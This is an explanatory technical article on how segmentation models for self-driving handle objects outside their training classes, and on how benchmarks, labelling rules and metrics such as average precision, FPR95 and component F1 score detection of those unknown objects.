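# Evaluating semantic segmentation with unknown classes: weighing dangerous errors against coverage

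## What a segmentation model does with objects it was never taught

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class label, such as road, person or car. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use it to work out where they can move and what is in the way. It is also used in medical imaging and industrial inspection. Neural networks now do most segmentation. They learn from photographs in which people have outlined each region by hand, using a list of classes chosen before the outlining starts.

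For street scenes, the list of classes usually comes from Cityscapes, a collection of images from 50 cities, most of them German. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) had annotators label 30 classes, then excluded those that were too rare, leaving 19 for evaluation. Finely labelling a single image took more than an hour and a half, and annotation effort was one of the criteria for choosing classes. A model trained on these 19 known classes has no label for unknown classes, such as a deer, a mattress or a crate that fell off a lorry. Researchers call this training closed-set because it assumes that every pixel the model encounters belongs to a class on the list.

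That presumption fails on real roads. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) show a street image in which a leading segmentation model of the time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence. Mistakes with more ordinary objects are more worrying. In *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) point out that an autonomous car may have a serious accident if a model labels lost cargo as road.

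The wrong label and the high confidence have different causes. The label is wrong because the network can only choose among the classes it knows. For each pixel, it computes a score (or logit) for each known class and assigns the class with the highest score. One of the nineteen scores is always the highest, and there is no twentieth score for "none of these". *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2022) compares this with object detection, where the problem is milder. A detector can leave a region without a box, but a segmentation model must output something for every pixel, so it systematically assigns unseen objects to known classes.

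The confidence comes from the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. For class *k* with score *s_k*:

*p_k* = exp(*s_k*) / Σ_j exp(*s_j*)

The softmax sum runs over the known classes only, so their probabilities must add up to one. As Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, all the probability is therefore divided among the known classes even when none of them fits. We can learn from softmax confidence which known class scored highest, but very little about whether that class was a decent match.

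Suppose a model has three classes, and a pixel of ordinary tarmac scores 11 for road, 7 for car and 7 for person. The softmax gives road a probability of about 96%. Now suppose a pixel of a crate, which doesn't closely resemble any of the three classes, scores 1, −3 and −3. Road again gets about 96%, because changing all the scores by the same amount leaves the softmax output unchanged. That output therefore doesn't show that the crate's scores were all 10 points lower.

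An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a stronger network can improve accuracy on known classes while confident mistakes on unknown ones get worse. They tested whole-image classification of aircraft, with 50 variants known and 50 withheld. When they replaced an older image encoder, ResNet50, with the much stronger DINOv2, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and classified correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among the withheld aircraft on which the classifier was at least 90% confident, the share it accepted as known also rose, from 48% to 87%. Aircraft variants look alike, which makes this a harsh test, and the figures will not transfer to objects such as a crate on a road.

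Adding classes to the list helps only with the objects someone thought to add. Gasperini and colleagues make a similar objection to open-vocabulary models, which match image content to text descriptions instead of a short fixed list. These models can name far more things, but they still rely on a vision-language model having been trained on the concept.

### Overriding the label

The usual remedy leaves the classifier's list alone and adds a second opinion about each pixel. In Grcić and Šegvić's version, which is typical, it works like this:

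1. The network computes the class scores for a pixel, and the highest one supplies a provisional label.
2. A further calculation, often on the same internal features, produces an anomaly score: one number that is higher the less the pixel resembles the known classes.
3. The system compares the anomaly score with a threshold that its developers fixed beforehand.
4. If the score is above the threshold, "unknown" replaces the provisional label. Otherwise the label stands.

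Answering "unknown" in this way is called rejection. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 3D points from a laser scanner rather than camera images, with 19 known classes and "outlier" as the twentieth answer.

The override can produce two kinds of error: missed unknowns, where a pixel of an unknown object scores below the threshold and keeps a known-class label, and false alarms, where a pixel of a known class scores above the threshold and loses its label. Lowering the threshold can only reduce missed unknowns and add false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. How bad this trade-off is depends on how well the anomaly score separates the two groups of pixels. If a cloud scores higher than an unknown crate, any threshold that catches the crate also flags the cloud. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues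 (2026) describe detectors that flag sky and trees because the clouds or colours look unusual.

Methods differ mostly in where the anomaly score comes from.

- **Softmax confidence or entropy.** The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability, or else the entropy −Σ *p_k* log *p_k*, which is largest when the probability spreads evenly over the classes. It costs almost nothing to compute, and it inherits the blindness of the crate example. A close relative, MaxLogit, uses the highest raw class score instead and so keeps the information that the softmax discards.
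- **Feature density.** Blum and colleagues fit a statistical model to the network's internal features on training images, then score a new pixel by how improbable its features are under that model.
- **Mask rejection.** Some newer networks propose whole regions and classify each region, and Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, noticed that the parts of such a network tend to specialise, each acting as a yes-or-no detector for one class. They add up the votes for all known classes and treat a pixel with hardly any votes as unknown.
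- **Training with pasted-in outliers.** Developers cut objects out of an unrelated photo collection, paste them into street scenes and train the network to give those pixels a high anomaly score.

Adding up the votes also helps avoid false alarms at the boundaries between classes. Where road meets sidewalk, both classes get a middling vote. A score based only on the highest vote is therefore low and raises a false alarm, whereas the sum of the two votes is still fairly high.

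The last kind of score is really a training method, and developers combine it with the others. Nayal and colleagues used it to improve their mask-rejection score, retraining only 0.21% of the network's parameters on Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) instead describes mixing whole COCO images into the training set, 297 of them to 2,975 Cityscapes images in each pass. Both versions depend on a network trained with objects such as sofas and zebras also reacting to others, such as a fallen exhaust pipe.

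### What the standard score leaves out

The usual measure of a segmentation model is intersection over union, or IoU. Take the class road. A true positive is a road pixel that the model labels road. A false positive is a pixel of something else that the model labels road, and a false negative is a road pixel to which it gives some other label. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where prediction and truth overlap, divided by the area covered by either. For example, if a class has 90 true positive pixels, 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, its IoU is 90/120, or 75%. Benchmarks count pixels over the whole test set, compute an IoU for each class and report the mean over classes, the mIoU.

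If a suitcase of 12 pixels lies on that road and the model labels all of it road, the definition above gives 12 more false positives, and the IoU should drop to 90/132, or 68%. On Cityscapes it stays at 75%, because pixels that belong to none of the evaluated classes count as "void" and are left out of the score. In their supplement, Cordts and colleagues list what falls into one of these void classes, "dynamic": movable trash bins, buggies, luggage, animals, chairs and tables. Most of these would be hazards in the lane ahead. The baseline networks in the paper also ignored void pixels during training, so they were neither corrected in training nor penalized in testing for labelling a suitcase as road.

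Cityscapes excludes void pixels from scoring for good reasons. It is meant to compare models on its known classes, and annotators also used void for regions they could not make out, so counting every void pixel as an unknown object would be wrong. But because of this exclusion, even a high mIoU doesn't show how a model handles unknown objects. Grcić and Šegvić's open-IoU addresses this by counting the suitcase's pixels as errors for the road class when a model labels them as road.

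*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) shows that a model with a higher mIoU can be far worse at finding unknown objects. The paper tests a model with an mIoU of 83% on Cityscapes, using its softmax entropy to detect obstacles on the road in LostAndFound-NoKnown, a dataset with much the same cameras, lighting and region as Cityscapes. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, the system also flagged 14.9% of the ordinary pixels in the road area. Training with COCO objects as stand-in unknowns reduced that figure to 1.15% and lowered the mIoU by about two points.

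### An invented road scene

An invented example makes the threshold's effect easier to see. The scene has 100,000 pixels, of which 98,000 belong to known classes and 2,000 to an unknown object, such as lost cargo.

Without rejection, the model labels 93,100 of the 98,000 known pixels correctly and gives the other 4,900 the wrong known class. That is 95% accuracy on known pixels, which looks good. But the model also mislabels all 2,000 unknown pixels, because it can only assign known classes. It labels 1,200 of them, more than half of the cargo, as road, and so treats them as free surface.

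The developers then add an anomaly score and try two thresholds. Threshold A, the higher one, marks 1,200 of the unknown pixels and 1,960 of the known ones as "unknown". Of those known pixels, 980 already had the wrong label. Threshold B marks 1,900 unknown pixels and 19,600 known ones, and 2,940 of those known pixels already had the wrong label.

| Pixels in the invented scene | No rejection | Threshold A | Threshold B |
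|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known, keeps the correct label | 93,100 | 92,120 | 76,440 |
| Known, keeps a wrong label | 4,900 | 3,920 | 1,960 |
| Known, marked "unknown" (false alarm) | 0 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
| Unknown, marked "unknown" | 0 | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Unknown, keeps a known-class label (missed) | 2,000 | 800 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Some rejection seems worthwhile here. With threshold A, the system finds 1,200 pixels of cargo but loses 980 correct labels. The other 980 false alarms removed incorrect labels, and it is not clear that a fair measure should count those against the system.

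Going from A to B is a much worse trade. It finds another 700 pixels of cargo but deletes another 15,680 correct labels, about 22 for each pixel gained. It also removes another 1,960 wrong labels from known pixels, which helps somewhat. But a fifth of the known part of the scene is now blank, and coverage, the share of all pixels that keep a known-class label, has fallen to 78.5%.

Whether 19,600 false alarms are too many depends on where they are, which the table does not show. If most are in the sky, they matter little, but if they are on the lane ahead, the car may brake for nothing or be unable to continue. The table also does not show what the missed pixels are. The 100 that B misses could be a thin rim around cargo that the system has otherwise found, or one whole small object that it has missed. The 800 that A misses are harmless if the car treats them as a wall, but dangerous if it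 treats them as open road.

A cautious engineer could argue for B because it misses an eighth as many unknown pixels as A, as the bottom of the table shows. Someone who has to plan a route from the output could argue for A, using the top of the table. Both would be reading the counts correctly, so deciding which setting is better requires choosing a measure.

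## Deciding what counts as unknown and assembling the test images

In the invented scene, 2,000 pixels were already labeled as unknown object and 98,000 as known classes. With real photographs, testers have to decide which pixels count as unknown before they compute any score. Their choice can make the same detector look nearly usable or hopeless on the same images.

### What counts as unknown

A mattress, a car lying on its roof and a fallen tree could each block a lane. The mattress belongs to a new class because no Cityscapes class covers it. The car is an unusual example of a known class. The tree is ordinary vegetation, also a known class, and only its location is unusual. A vehicle should stop for all three, but the mattress is the only one for which a segmentation model has no correct label.

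Researchers use the word "anomaly" for different parts of this list. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, reserve it for objects that fit none of the training classes, and they explicitly exclude a car in a novel colour. Shoeb and colleagues use it in nearly the opposite way, for a rare instance of a known class, such as an atypical vehicle, and call an object of a new class "out-of-distribution". Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of 78 road datasets, found that in video research an anomaly is often a behaviour, such as a traffic violation. They would call the fallen tree an obstacle. Readers therefore need to know how a study defines "anomaly" to interpret its score for "anomaly segmentation".

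Chan and colleagues run a separate test for obstacles, which they define as any non-drivable region on the road, whether or not its class is known. This is closer to what a driver cares about, but it doesn't quite match what an anomaly score measures. A good anomaly score is low on a pedestrian, because "person" is a known class, and a strict obstacle test would count that as a miss. They avoid this problem by choosing obstacles that are also outside the Cityscapes classes, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the older LostAndFound dataset to test the detection of lost cargo. That dataset counts children and bicycles as obstacles, so Chan and colleagues removed those images before testing anomaly detectors on it. The remaining images form LostAndFound-NoKnown.

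Pixels that fit neither group are labeled void and excluded from scoring, as in Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues use void for background mountains and water, street lights, and cases they could not decide. Some void is unavoidable, but a detector's output on void pixels does not affect its score, so an approver should read the void rule to see which mistakes are not counted.

Datasets differ on whether a rickshaw counts as unknown, and this can change a model's score. Chan and colleagues concede that the border between cars, vans and rickshaws is fuzzy, yet their anomaly images include rickshaws as unknown objects. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) describes *ISSU*, a dataset of Indian roads that makes auto-rickshaws void because they are too common there to be anomalous. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition*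 (2021) criticises an earlier test that treated cars as known and rickshaws as unknown, on the grounds that the two look too similar. A model that labels every rickshaw "car" makes errors on Chan and colleagues' images but loses nothing in ISSU. Either rule is acceptable, but anyone approving a system needs to know which one was used to score it.

### Which part of the image counts

A tester can score the whole image or only the road. Whole-image scoring includes clouds, shopfronts and treetops, where detectors can raise many false alarms. Road-only scoring marks everything outside the road as void, because unusual things there, such as an odd-looking roof, are unlikely to hurt anyone.

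ISSU allows both, and the difference can be large. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, Laskar and colleagues found that one detector, PixOOD, falsely flagged 39% of the known pixels over the whole image but only 4% of those on the road. Both tests used the same unknown pixels, and therefore the same threshold, so the difference came only from which known pixels were counted. In the invented scene, if all 19,600 of threshold B's false alarms fell in the sky, a road-only test would count none of them.

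Road-only scoring is reasonable for a system that brakes for things in its lane, but it depends on knowing where the road is. Annotators mark the road in the benchmarks, whereas in a vehicle, as Shoeb and colleagues point out, another network usually has to supply the road region. If that network leaves a crate out of the region because it doesn't look like road, the unknown-object detector may never examine it. A deer on the verge is also outside the region until it steps onto the road. Blum and colleagues preferred to use the whole image for a different reason. Objects differ so much in texture from bare road that the two are fairly easy to separate, and buildings make a harder comparison. They therefore labelled the background as well when they adapted LostAndFound for their Fishyscapes benchmark.

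### How common the unknowns are

Unknown objects make up 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly half of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, and 0.12% in RoadObstacle21, the obstacle half. Neither figure estimates how often a car encounters such objects. Chan and colleagues chose web photographs for RoadAnomaly21 only if they showed at least one anomaly. Blum and colleagues dropped LostAndFound frames without objects. Pinggera and colleagues cite 25,000 crashes from road debris in the United States, reported in 2004. That is a good reason to test, but the count doesn't show how many hours of driving pass between encounters with debris.

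The share matters because some scores depend on it. At threshold A in the invented scene, the system marks 3,160 pixels "unknown", and 1,200 of them, or 38%, really are unknown. Now shrink the cargo to 200 pixels and let known classes fill the rest. If the detector still finds 60% of unknown pixels and still falsely flags 2% of known ones, it marks 2,116 pixels and only 120 are right, about 6%. The detector is no worse, but its alarms have become much less trustworthy. (Rarity also changes which threshold is best.)

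To measure how often a car would brake unnecessarily, testers also need hours of ordinary driving footage in which nothing unknown appears. None of the four datasets compared below provides such footage.

### Whether the known classes have labels too

LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* mark each pixel only as unknown (or obstacle), not unknown, or void. With these labels, a tester could not complete the table for the invented scene. At threshold A, the 92,120 known pixels labelled correctly and the 3,920 labelled incorrectly would merge into a single row. The tester also could not see that half of the 1,960 false alarms removed labels that were wrong anyway.

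Shoeb and colleagues describe the common workaround of measuring the known classes on the original training dataset and the unknown objects on another. Because the two scores come from different images, they can't show how rejection affects the known classes in a scene that contains an unknown object. ISSU has labels for both in the same images, as does Yan and colleagues' DriveOSS for laser scans. Full labelling is expensive, which is probably why the older tests lack it.

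| Test set | Images | Unknown pixels | Other pixels that count | Labels besides void | Where the unknown objects come from |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 0.12% | 15.3% | Obstacle, road | Real objects placed on German streets |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 2.1% | 85.8% | Unknown, known | Cut-outs pasted into Cityscapes images |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | 0.23% | 81.1% | Unknown, known | LostAndFound images with new labels |
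| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 13.8% | 82.2% | Unknown, known | Web photographs |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 0.12% | 39.1% | Obstacle, road | Real objects placed on Swiss and German roads |
| ISSU, static | 980 | 2.18% | 89.6% | 19 known classes, anomaly | Indian traffic |
| ISSU, video | 1,140 | 1.20% | 85.6% | 19 known classes, anomaly | Indian traffic, dashcam |

The remaining pixels in each row are void, so about 85% of the image is not scored in LostAndFound-NoKnown. The shares for Fishyscapes Lost & Found describe its 100 public validation images. For LostAndFound, the table uses the 15.3% counted by Chan and colleagues. Laskar and colleagues give 39.1%, which is also their figure for RoadObstacle21, so it looks like a copying error.

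Each way of getting unknown objects into an image loses some realism. Pasted objects have the wrong shadows. Placing real objects on the road avoids this, but for safety researchers usually choose quiet roads, and Shoeb and colleagues complain that the resulting scenes are too simple. Web photographs show unstaged animals and vehicles, but often not from where a car's camera would be, which is why Shoeb and colleagues left RoadAnomaly, the collection that RoadAnomaly21 extends, out of their survey. ISSU has unstaged scenes of cluttered traffic, but all from one country.

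### How Laskar and colleagues built ISSU

Laskar and colleagues built ISSU by relabelling existing collections of Indian road images. It has 3,436 training images and 762 validation images, none of which contains an object labelled as an anomaly. The 980 static test images come from the same kind of recording, so a team can train and test under matching conditions. The video part has 21,118 frames from a consumer dashcam with poorer image quality, and 1,140 of them are labelled. A team can also train on Cityscapes and test on ISSU. Comparing results across these setups helps separate the difficulty of unknown objects from the difficulty of a new country or camera.

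Seven annotators trained until they agreed with the Cityscapes labels 95% of the time, then worked on the labels for two months. They used the 19 Cityscapes classes with some changes. "Road" includes the drivable ground beside it, since Indian roads often have no clear edge. Traffic cones and short traffic poles count as anomalies instead of belonging to the "traffic sign" class.

An object gets the anomaly label only if it belongs to none of the 19 classes and is on the road or within 2 metres of it. Annotators judged this distance by eye. Examples include tyres, animals, piles of stones, street vendors' fruit and deep potholes. In both the training and test images, objects outside the 19 classes are labelled void if they are farther away or if they are common, such as banners and auto-rickshaws.

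The 2-metre band is a sensible compromise because it covers the verge without requiring annotators to classify objects on balconies. Someone approving a vehicle would find the rule on frequent objects harder to accept. ISSU doesn't count the model's predictions on auto-rickshaws, which may well be the unlisted objects that cars in India encounter most often.

Because the labels are so detailed, the same test images support four protocols:

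| Protocol | Known-class pixels that count | Unknown pixels count? | Confusing two known classes counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road obstacles | Road only | Yes | No |
| Road anomaly | All | Yes | No |
| Open-set | All | Yes | Yes |
| Closed-set | All | No | Yes |

The closed-set protocol is the usual Cityscapes test with the unknown objects labeled void. Laskar and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound for the open-set result.

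### Faults that spoil a test

Fishyscapes Static tests detectors on objects pasted into street scenes, which is also how many of them are trained. Blum and colleagues took the objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, using twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as dog, sofa and boat. All twelve are also categories in COCO, the usual source of training outliers. A detector may therefore score well because it was trained on dogs and sofas, or because it detects the edges and lighting of a cut-out, and neither helps much with a real crate. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is typical. It is trained on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes and tested on five datasets, including Fishyscapes Static. The other four use real photographs, which partly guards against this problem.

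Blum and colleagues foresaw some of this, arguing that if the unknown objects are public, nobody can tell whether a detector has learned to separate Cityscapes from everything else or only from those particular objects. They kept the large test sets hidden and planned to paste in new objects from the web every three months. They also added the real Lost & Found images to expose methods that detect pasting, but none of these steps stops a developer from training on COCO.

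*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) warns that training on real outliers can make scores too optimistic when those outliers are related to the test objects, and its method trains on generated outliers instead. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested six detectors on three datasets, none of them street scenes, and found that training with one class of anomaly improved detection of similar anomalies but worsened detection of dissimilar ones. If the same holds on roads, a test set full of objects similar to the training outliers would show the improvement without revealing that detection of other objects had become worse.

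Benchmarks generally allow outlier training. *OoDIS* (2024), which relabels the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and Fishyscapes images object by object, explicitly permits training on COCO. This is reasonable, since the deployed system may use COCO too, but a ranking can then mix detectors that were trained on dogs labelled as outliers with detectors that weren't.

Pretraining causes a similar problem that is much harder to trace. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) notes that the pretraining data of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, may include the very categories that later serve as unknowns. The survey recommends testing on specialised material such as pathology slides, which doesn't help anyone who has to test a car. It is also debatable whether prior exposure is a fault here, because the vehicle will use the same pretrained network,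 with the same prior exposure to objects such as mattresses. But a test that uses such objects can't show how the system handles an object that was rare or absent in pretraining.

Leakage can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a study of documents and text, a detector scored 0.326, below chance, on an "unknown" class because it correctly classified as familiar a class that had been in its training data. After retraining without that class, it scored 0.911. The study also checked 24 standard pairs of known and unknown data and concluded that building a test from two separate datasets, the usual method, does not introduce this leak. BDD-Anomaly, a road-scene test, has a similar problem because its unknowns are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, which all appear in Cityscapes. The appendix to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* cites this overlap and labelling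 mistakes as reasons for leaving BDD-Anomaly out of its experiments.

A more ordinary fault is that Chan and colleagues, by default, delete any predicted region under 500 pixels in the anomaly half and under 50 in the obstacle half, to suppress small false alarms. They say they based these limits on the smallest true objects, but the appendix lists true anomalies as small as 122 pixels and obstacles as small as 18. A detector could therefore outline such an object perfectly and get no credit.

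In practice, the filter mostly hides false alarms. On RoadObstacle21, it cut the false-alarm regions of an entropy-maximization detector from 758 to 158, while the number of missed obstacles stayed at 177 of 388. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, it also removed some correct detections. The SynBoost detector missed 107 of 165 objects with the filter and 97 without it. Shoeb and colleagues object both to hiding false alarms and to losing detections.

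ISSU instead ignores true anomalies smaller than 7 × 7 pixels. LostAndFound's camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so a 10 cm cube 40 metres ahead is about 6 pixels wide and covers about 33 pixels. Either limit would exclude it. A size filter is legitimate only if the vehicle uses the same one, because otherwise the score describes a different system from the one on the road.

A test set can have thousands of frames but very few kinds of unknown. Chan and colleagues count 7 kinds of object in 12 scenes across the 1,043 images of LostAndFound-NoKnown, because many of the images are neighbouring frames of the same video. (Pinggera and colleagues count 37 obstacle types in the full dataset, presumably because they use finer groups.) RoadAnomaly21 has a tenth as many images but 26 kinds in 100 scenes. PANIC, the test set in *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), has 58 unknown categories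 in 800 images. Pixel counts are even more misleading. Fishyscapes Static has about 45 million unknown pixels, all from the same twelve classes. An error margin that treats those pixels as independent will be far too narrow, and resampling whole scenes or kinds of object would be better. Chan and colleagues say that their benchmark, despite its greater variety, cannot certify a system for the road.

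### What a test report must state

- The known classes, the rule for calling an object unknown, and how the testers labelled borderline objects such as vans and rickshaws.
- What is void, and what share of all pixels it covers.
- The region scored. If it is the road only, whether annotators drew the region or the system found it.
- The share of unknown pixels, and how many images contain no unknown object.
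- The number of kinds of unknown object and of separate scenes, next to the number of images.
- Whether the same images carry labels for the known classes.
- How the unknown objects got into the images, and in which places, weather and cameras.
- The outlier data and pretraining behind the detector, with any test categories known to occur in them.
- The smallest true object that counts, any size filter on the output, and whether the vehicle runs that filter. If it doesn't, the unfiltered score as well.

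## Scoring how well unknown pixels are found

Once a test set has labels, testers can check how well the anomaly score separates unknown pixels from known ones. This is a two-class problem in which "positive" means unknown. A true positive is an unknown pixel that the system marks "unknown", and a false positive is a known pixel that it marks "unknown". The model's choice of known class for the remaining pixels doesn't matter here, but it will in the next section.

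Nearly every score combines three ratios:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of unknown pixels that the system marks.
- The false positive rate is the share of known pixels that it marks.
- Precision is the share of marked pixels that really are unknown.

| Invented scene | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True positive rate | 60% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% |
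| Precision | 38% | 8.8% |

Precision is this low because known pixels outnumber unknown ones 49 to 1. If π is the share of unknown pixels among those that count, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Neither rate depends on π, because each concerns only one kind of pixel, so most disagreements between pixel scores come down to whether precision is part of the score.

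Testers can compute a score for each image and average the results, or pool the pixels of the whole test set and compute one score. Shoeb and colleagues pool them in their 2025 survey. Pooling applies one threshold to every image, as a vehicle probably would, but images with large unknown objects dominate the result.

### Area under the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for random scores. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known pixel, so it is a reasonable first check of whether an anomaly score is at all informative.

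For the invented scene, joining thresholds A and B to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of about 93%. But 78 of those 93 points come from thresholds lower than B, at which the system marks more than a fifth of the known scene as unknown. Nobody would drive with those settings, so the area mostly measures behaviour that will never occur.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) shows how much the ROC area can overstate performance. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, where only 0.23% of pixels are unknown, plain softmax confidence has a ROC area of 87% but an average precision of 6%. Maskomaly, a detector built on a mask-based network, reaches 94.5% and 17%, respectively. Yan and Elger add a search for gaps in the road region and use CLIP to check whether each gap holds a known class.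 This raises the ROC area by less than 3 points and the average precision by 50 points.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP), which many papers call AuPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In practice, it is a sum over thresholds from the strictest to the loosest:

AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) · P_n

*R_n* and *P_n* are the recall and precision at the *n*th threshold, and the formula weights each precision by the recall gained at that step. With only A, B and a threshold that marks everything, the invented scene gives 0.60 × 38% + 0.35 × 8.8% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 26%. This figure is rough because a real test uses far more thresholds, but it is much lower than 93%.

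*SegmentMeIfYouCan* uses AP as its main pixel score because it emphasises the rarer class. But AP changes with how rare that class is, even if the detector stays the same. If the cargo shrinks to 200 pixels, as in the previous section, AP falls from 26% to under 4%, while the ROC area stays at 93%.

APs from different test sets therefore shouldn't be compared, and each should be read alongside its base rate, which is the AP that random scores would get. The base rate equals the share of unknown pixels among the evaluated pixels, about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) reports an AP of 14.6% on RoadAnomaly21, about the same as chance, and 51.3% on RoadObstacle21, far above it. The method uses SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model,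 to outline the road, and gives a high anomaly score to any pixel that SAM 2 doesn't classify as road. This works when only the road is evaluated, but on whole images it also flags buildings and trees. Varghese and colleagues say they designed the method for the road.

AP also averages over thresholds, but a vehicle uses a single one. Most of a detector's AP can come from large, obvious objects, even if it does badly on the last few percent of unknown pixels.

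### FPR95

FPR95 concerns those last few percent. It is the lowest false positive rate at which the system still finds at least 95% of unknown pixels:

FPR95 = min { FPR(δ) : TPR(δ) ≥ 0.95 }

where δ is the threshold. In the invented scene this is threshold B, so FPR95 is 20%, and it would stay at 20% if the cargo were rarer. For a safety case it seems the natural pixel score, since it fixes how much the system must find and then shows what that costs.

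The false positive rate at 95% detection measures only one point on the curve, and the position of that point depends on the hardest unknown pixels. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) also reports the rate at 90% detection. On RoadAnomaly, the paper's detector, Clipomaly, falsely flags 6.8% of known pixels when it finds 90% of the unknown ones, and 14.9% when it finds 95%. Maskomaly's rate rises only from 12.0% to 12.9%. Clipomaly is therefore clearly better at 90% and worse at 95%, and nothing about driving makes 95% the right level for the comparison.

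FPR95 also seems hard to reproduce. When Yan and Elger ran Maskomaly on RoadAnomaly, they got an FPR95 of 28.9%, more than twice the figure in Reichard and colleagues' paper, although the two AP values were within about 2 points of each other. The settings may have differed.

A change that improves AP can worsen FPR95. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) first score each pixel by how improbable its features are under the known classes. They then use SAM 3, a newer relative of SAM 2, to average the scores within segments and to give the lowest score in the image to regions it recognises as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, the SAM 3 steps raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. Delić and colleagues consider the loss offset by the gain. That is true on a leaderboard sorted by AP, but a vehicle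 that has to find nearly all unknown pixels would do better without those steps. They attribute part of the rise in FPR95 to averaging, which can spread high scores over whole segments of known classes. The other step may also do harm, since it gives the lowest score to any object that SAM 3 mistakes for road.

### True positive rate at 5% false positives

This score turns the question around, fixing the false alarms and measuring how much the system finds:

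TPR5 = max { TPR(δ) : FPR(δ) ≤ 0.05 }

In the invented scene, a straight line between A and B puts it at about 66%. TPR5 is most useful where FPR95 has collapsed. On ISSU's video images, with only the road scored and with matching Indian training images, Delić and colleagues list a detector called EAM with an FPR95 of 96%. That figure shows that some unknown pixels are practically out of EAM's reach, but not whether it finds 30% or 90% of them at a bearable rate of false alarms. (Its AP of 62% is higher than that of RbA, whose FPR95 is 34%, so it evidently finds quite a lot.)

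However, a 5% false positive rate is lenient. In the invented scene, it allows 4,900 false alarm pixels, more than twice the area of the cargo. On RoadObstacle21, even a detector that found every obstacle pixel would have a precision below 6% at that rate. A tester who cares about needless braking should use the same score measured at a much lower false positive rate.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

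Suppose the 100 unknown pixels that threshold B misses in the invented scene are a whole brick, and the 1,900 that it finds are a crate. The true positive rate is still 95%, which is all that FPR95 requires, even though the system has missed one of the two objects completely. An object twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels, so pixel scores also give more weight to nearby objects.

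*SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore adds scores for connected regions, or components. It groups neighbouring pixels with the same label, including diagonal neighbours, and compares true regions with predicted ones. For a true region *k*, the overlap score is

sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|

where *P* is the union of all predicted regions that touch *k*, and *A* contains the pixels of all other true regions. This is ordinary IoU except that *A* is removed from the union. Without that change, one prediction neatly covering two neighbouring crates of equal size would score only about 50% on each. With it, the score is close to 100%, which makes sense because a driver needs to know that the area is blocked, not how many crates are in it.

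The positive predictive value (PPV) starts instead from a predicted region and gives the share of its pixels that lie on true unknown objects. Used alone, it favors detectors that predict few unknown pixels. In Shoeb and colleagues' survey, softmax confidence has a mean PPV of 62% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, compared with 45% for the gradient-based detector PGN. But softmax confidence has a mean sIoU of 14%, compared with PGN's 50%, because it finds so little of the unknown objects.

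F1 combines the two. A true region counts as found if its sIoU is above a limit τ, and a predicted region counts as false if its PPV is τ or lower. With TP regions found, FN missed and FP false,

F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

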